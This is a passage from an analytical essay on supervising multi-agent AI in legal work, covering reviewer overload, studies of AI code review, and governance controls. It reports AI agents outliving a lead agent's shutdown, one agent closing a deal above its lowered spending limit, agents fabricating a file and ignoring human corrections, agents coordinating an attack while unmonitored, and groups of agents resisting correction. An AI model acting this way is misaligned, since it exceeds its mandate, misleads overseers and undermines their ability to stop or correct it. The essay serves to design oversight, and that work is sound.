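In an emergency, administrators can revoke an agent's identity, as they can in Claude Tag. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, which Gradient Institute wrote for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes two ways this can fail. If a lead agent has started other agents, they may keep running after somebody shuts down the lead, unless the shutdown also applies to them. An agent may also check its permission only once. In the institute's example, a company authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on server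 hardware, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during the negotiation. The agent checked its authority only at the beginning, so it closes a deal above the new limit.

### Two hundred items a day

Suppose the law firm runs 20 agents on the acquisition, and each produces ten items a day that need review, such as a draft clause or a reply to the seller. One lawyer can review 40 items properly in an eight-hour day, or one every 12 minutes, but she receives 200. If she reviews only 40 a day, she will be 800 items behind after a five-day week, which is another four weeks' work. If she looks at all 200, she has less than two and a half minutes for each. Five lawyers could keep up, but the firm would lose much of the saving, and each lawyer would see only a fifth of the work.

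A random sample of 40 has a 20% chance of including a given faulty item. If an agent repeats the same error in five items, the chance of including at least one of them rises to about 68%. When two items cause harm only in combination, as with the definition of "Key Customer" and the condition that used it, the sample has only about a 4% chance of including both.

The agents' messages to one another add to what the lawyer has to read. Twenty agents can form 190 pairs, since n agents have n(n − 1)/2, so one message a day between each pair would nearly double her reading. With 40 agents, the items would double to 400, but the pairs would rise to 780. Most pairs probably have no reason to communicate, but she can't always tell in advance which messages will matter. If 19 of the 20 agents communicated only through a lead agent, she would have only 19 channels to watch, but the lead could omit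 something important when passing messages on.

### How a software company coped

Software companies already have this problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI within a year. Output was measured by the number of pull requests added to the company's code. A pull request is a proposed change that a colleague normally reviews before it is added. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

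The company reached its target in the tenth month. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of human reviewers rose only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

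The usual measures of quality showed little of this. He and colleagues call the share of pull requests that the company accepted "essentially flat", although it slipped from 91% to 85%. The share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Neither figure shows that review was still working, because reviewers who approve more readily can keep the acceptance rate steady, and reversals become a smaller share when the total number of changes grows quickly. The researchers conclude that quality didn't suddenly drop, but they can't rule out defects that take longer to appear.

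Reviewers don't seem to have been especially lenient with AI. Compared with other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, AI-written ones drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to a decision. They were no less likely to get a human review. People therefore seem to have looked at less of the work more because of its volume than because they trusted AI. Towards the end, the company also began approving some changes automatically. This evidence comes from only one company, which was enthusiastic about AI and set no limit on what its developers could spend on AI tools.

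Other studies of software development have mixed findings. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects accepted agents' pull requests faster than people's, on average. But pull requests from four of the five agents studied also received more comments, so faster acceptance doesn't necessarily mean less attention. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people made with AI in open-source projects closed without explicit review. Contributors who didn't own the code got these AI-assisted pull requests approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than even core members did.

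*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations. Human review was typically 8.1 percentage points less common for AI pull requests than for others, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. Review was least common for "fleet operators", who appear to be developers running many agents at once. People reviewed less than 30% of their pull requests, or about 40% counting only projects that stayed active throughout. The rate for the same group was only about 50% before agents were in use, so agents can't explain all of the shortfall.

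A law firm has more reason than a software company to worry about cursory review. Programmers can run automatic tests on a change and can often undo it the next day. Lawyers have no such tests for a purchase agreement, and once it is signed, the buyer needs the seller's consent to change it.

### Evidence in the agents' exchanges

Even a lawyer with time to review every agent's work could miss a problem if she checked each agent separately. Gradient Institute gives an example from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a chat. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event. OpenAI's o3 referred to a nonexistent list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and the agents then treated the file as proof that the list was real. They searched for the list for four days.

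A reviewer who opened the file would have found it empty, but would have had to trace it back to the message that prompted it to learn whether somebody had lost its contents. Sending an agent a correction also may not stop it. People saw the mistake and repeatedly told the agents that there was no list, but the agents kept searching until someone stepped in to end it, by which time each had spent more than eight hours on the search.

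In the acquisition with the outdated note, a supervisor who checked the law firm's agent and the buyer's agent separately would have found that each had done its work correctly. The supervisor would have had to read the messages between the agents to see that the law firm's agent never received news of the share purchase.

The institute suggests giving supervisors a diagram of how information moves between agents. It also recommends that agents pass on work using a standard form with fields for the sender, recipient, task and relevant background. A lawyer can scan forms faster than free text, and software can flag an empty field. In a law firm, information barriers also apply to whoever reads the exchanges, so one supervisor may not be allowed to read them all.

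In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had earlier cleared the agents' message board without realising what it was. It had deliberately turned off its monitoring for those tests, so the incident is better evidence of what can happen when nobody watches a group of agents than of how much good monitoring would miss.

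Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that a group of safe agents isn't necessarily a safe group. He cites research showing that agents that would each accept correction can resist it as a group. He also warns that copies of a model may go wrong together, and recommends monitoring them with a different model, ideally from a different family. A firm that finds one copy misbehaving should therefore probably pause every copy doing similar work until it knows the cause.

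More speculatively, he expects groups that go wrong to pursue more ambitious goals than their members would alone, though he says the evidence so far is mixed. His warning about trade-offs applies more directly to a law firm. Agents that communicate freely may coordinate in ways nobody wants, but if the firm stopped them from communicating, the tax adviser's news would not reach the agents that needed it.

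### A firm's own agents and a space shared with a client

How much a firm can do about this depends on who controls the other agents. Gradient Institute sorts groups of agents into three tiers. Under singular governance, one organisation controls all the agents. Under federated governance, several organisations control their own agents but accept common rules and infrastructure. In open environments, agents interact with unfamiliar parties on the internet, and there is no shared authority.

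A firm's own agents belong in the singular tier, but a deal room where the firm's agent works alongside the client's belongs in the federated tier, because neither side can inspect or switch off the other's agent. If the client only logs in as a guest and uses the firm's agent, the firm still controls every agent there. But the institute warns that a system can leave the singular tier without its owner noticing, when a customer or supplier starts using their own agent. It also says an "organisation" can be a single team, so two teams in the same firm might need the federated controls if an information barrier separates them.

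The institute names four practices that groups of agents put under stress. The table shows some of the controls it suggests for each.

| Practice | Among the firm's own agents | In a space shared with a client's agent |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Attribution (tracing an outcome to the agents and people behind it) | Log the whole chain of work, with an identity for each copy of an agent and a named owner | Keep a shared log in which each organisation signs its own entries |
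| Authorisation (making sure that an agent has a mandate) | Check permission again at every sensitive step | Have both agents restate the terms before they commit, then allow a cooling-off period |
| Oversight (watching, understanding and intervening) | Cap each reviewer's load and let her stop or undo the work | Report incidents to each other and monitor the whole group |
| Evaluation (testing whether the system is fit for its purpose) | Test the agents together and introduce faults on purpose | Run joint tests in a shared practice environment |

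Shared rules have to cover the meaning of words as well as the format of messages. In one of the institute's examples, a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent exchange a correctly completed order for 18 units of coffee, for delivery on 03-07-2026. The buyer expects 18 bags on 7 March, and the supplier plans to send 18 crates on 3 July. Parties to an acquisition could make the same mistake with "completion", which might mean the end of due diligence or the transfer of the company.

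The controls in the table are options rather than proven remedies, and the institute leaves each organisation to weigh their cost. A firm can adopt the controls for its own agents without asking anyone, but the federated controls need the client's agreement and sometimes the software company's. A small client is unlikely to pay for a shared test environment. Monitoring the whole group would also raise questions of legal privilege. A monitor could count messages and flag unusual patterns without opening the messages, but it would then miss an outdated assumption about the deal's structure.

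### Approval by email

The start-up Mixus built its product for lawyers around human approval. Its co-founder Elliot Katz, a former lawyer, presented the product to a group at Stanford in March 2026, and Stanford CodeX's *Email-Based AI Agents for Law Firms* (2026) records the discussion. A lawyer emails the agent a task and copies in colleagues. In the demonstration, a partner sends proposed investment terms and gets back a marked-up version and a list of issues. An associate on the same thread then has the agent shorten one deadline from 60 days to 30.

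A firm can divide a job into steps and name the person who must approve each one. Ordinary software enforces these approvals, so the agent can't persuade it to skip one. Katz says some firms require at least one partner to approve AI work before it goes to a client. The approval email then records who checked the work.

Benjamin, an audience member, asked what would stop busy people from approving work they hadn't read, and whether the system could slow reviewers down and make them show that they understood it. Katz replied that reviewers' names are on record, so they feel the same "social pressure" as an associate who checks a document today. Katz did not describe any test of understanding.

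Mixus's design is good at stopping an agent before it causes harm, and it makes clear who has to check. Knowing who had to check might have helped Jackie Lacey's lawyers, each of whom assumed that somebody else had looked up the citations. But their reputations were also at stake, and that risk didn't make them check. An approval email shows that the partner clicked or typed her consent, but not that she understood the draft. The firm could ask her to write one sentence on what would let the buyer withdraw from the deal, although she might copy it from the agent's summary.

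Katz also argues that review is easy because lawyers know their subject and have all the facts in one thread. This is less convincing when an important fact is in another organisation's thread. When a participant suggested that AI would leave lawyers more time for review, Katz agreed, but added that his customers were as busy as before and doing more work for more clients. If so, lawyers may not spend the time they save on checking the agents' work.

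### The case for fewer approvals

Each unnecessary approval request takes attention that a reviewer needs for the important ones. Gradient Institute describes how repeated requests wear people down until they approve by reflex. People also come to trust automated results too much, and may lose the skills to judge them. A firm that requires approval for everything could therefore get worse supervision than one that requires it for only a few things.

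The figures from He and colleagues are consistent with this, since reviewers with twice the work made no more comments and approved far more changes silently. They aren't direct proof, because a reviewer may read a change carefully and have nothing to add. The developers were also checking finished code, which is different from answering an agent that interrupts to ask whether it may open a folder or send an email.

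Suppose that 25 of the law firm's 200 daily items would leave the firm or be hard to undo. The lawyer could review all 25 for approval and spend the rest of her day checking a random 15 of the other 175. Limits and automatic checks would have to cover the remaining 160. The institute recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and, when the queue exceeds it, slowing the work, pausing less important agents or adding reviewers. It also suggests leaving some decisions to people so that they don't lose the skill of making them.

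The firm can add known errors to the queue to test whether lawyers catch them before approving drafts. If a lawyer finds nine of ten planted errors when she has plenty of time, but only five on a normal day, her workload is probably the problem. If she finds five either way, she may need training or better information. Someone must keep a list of the planted errors and remove any she misses before the drafts go out.

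Deciding which items are safe to leave out is difficult. When the law firm's agent moved the change-of-control clause to an appendix, nothing left the firm, and anyone could have moved the clause back. The move would have been one of the 175, and the chance of a lawyer seeing it that day would have been about one in twelve. Even if she had seen it, she would probably have found nothing wrong, because the plan was still to buy the assets.

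The firm needed an approval when the plan changed. Once the tax adviser recommended buying shares, the deal room could have reopened every item that depended on the old structure and held up the signing until a lawyer approved them again. That would have added only a few approvals to the deal. But the software could have found those items only if each agent had recorded, when it did the work, which structure it was assuming.
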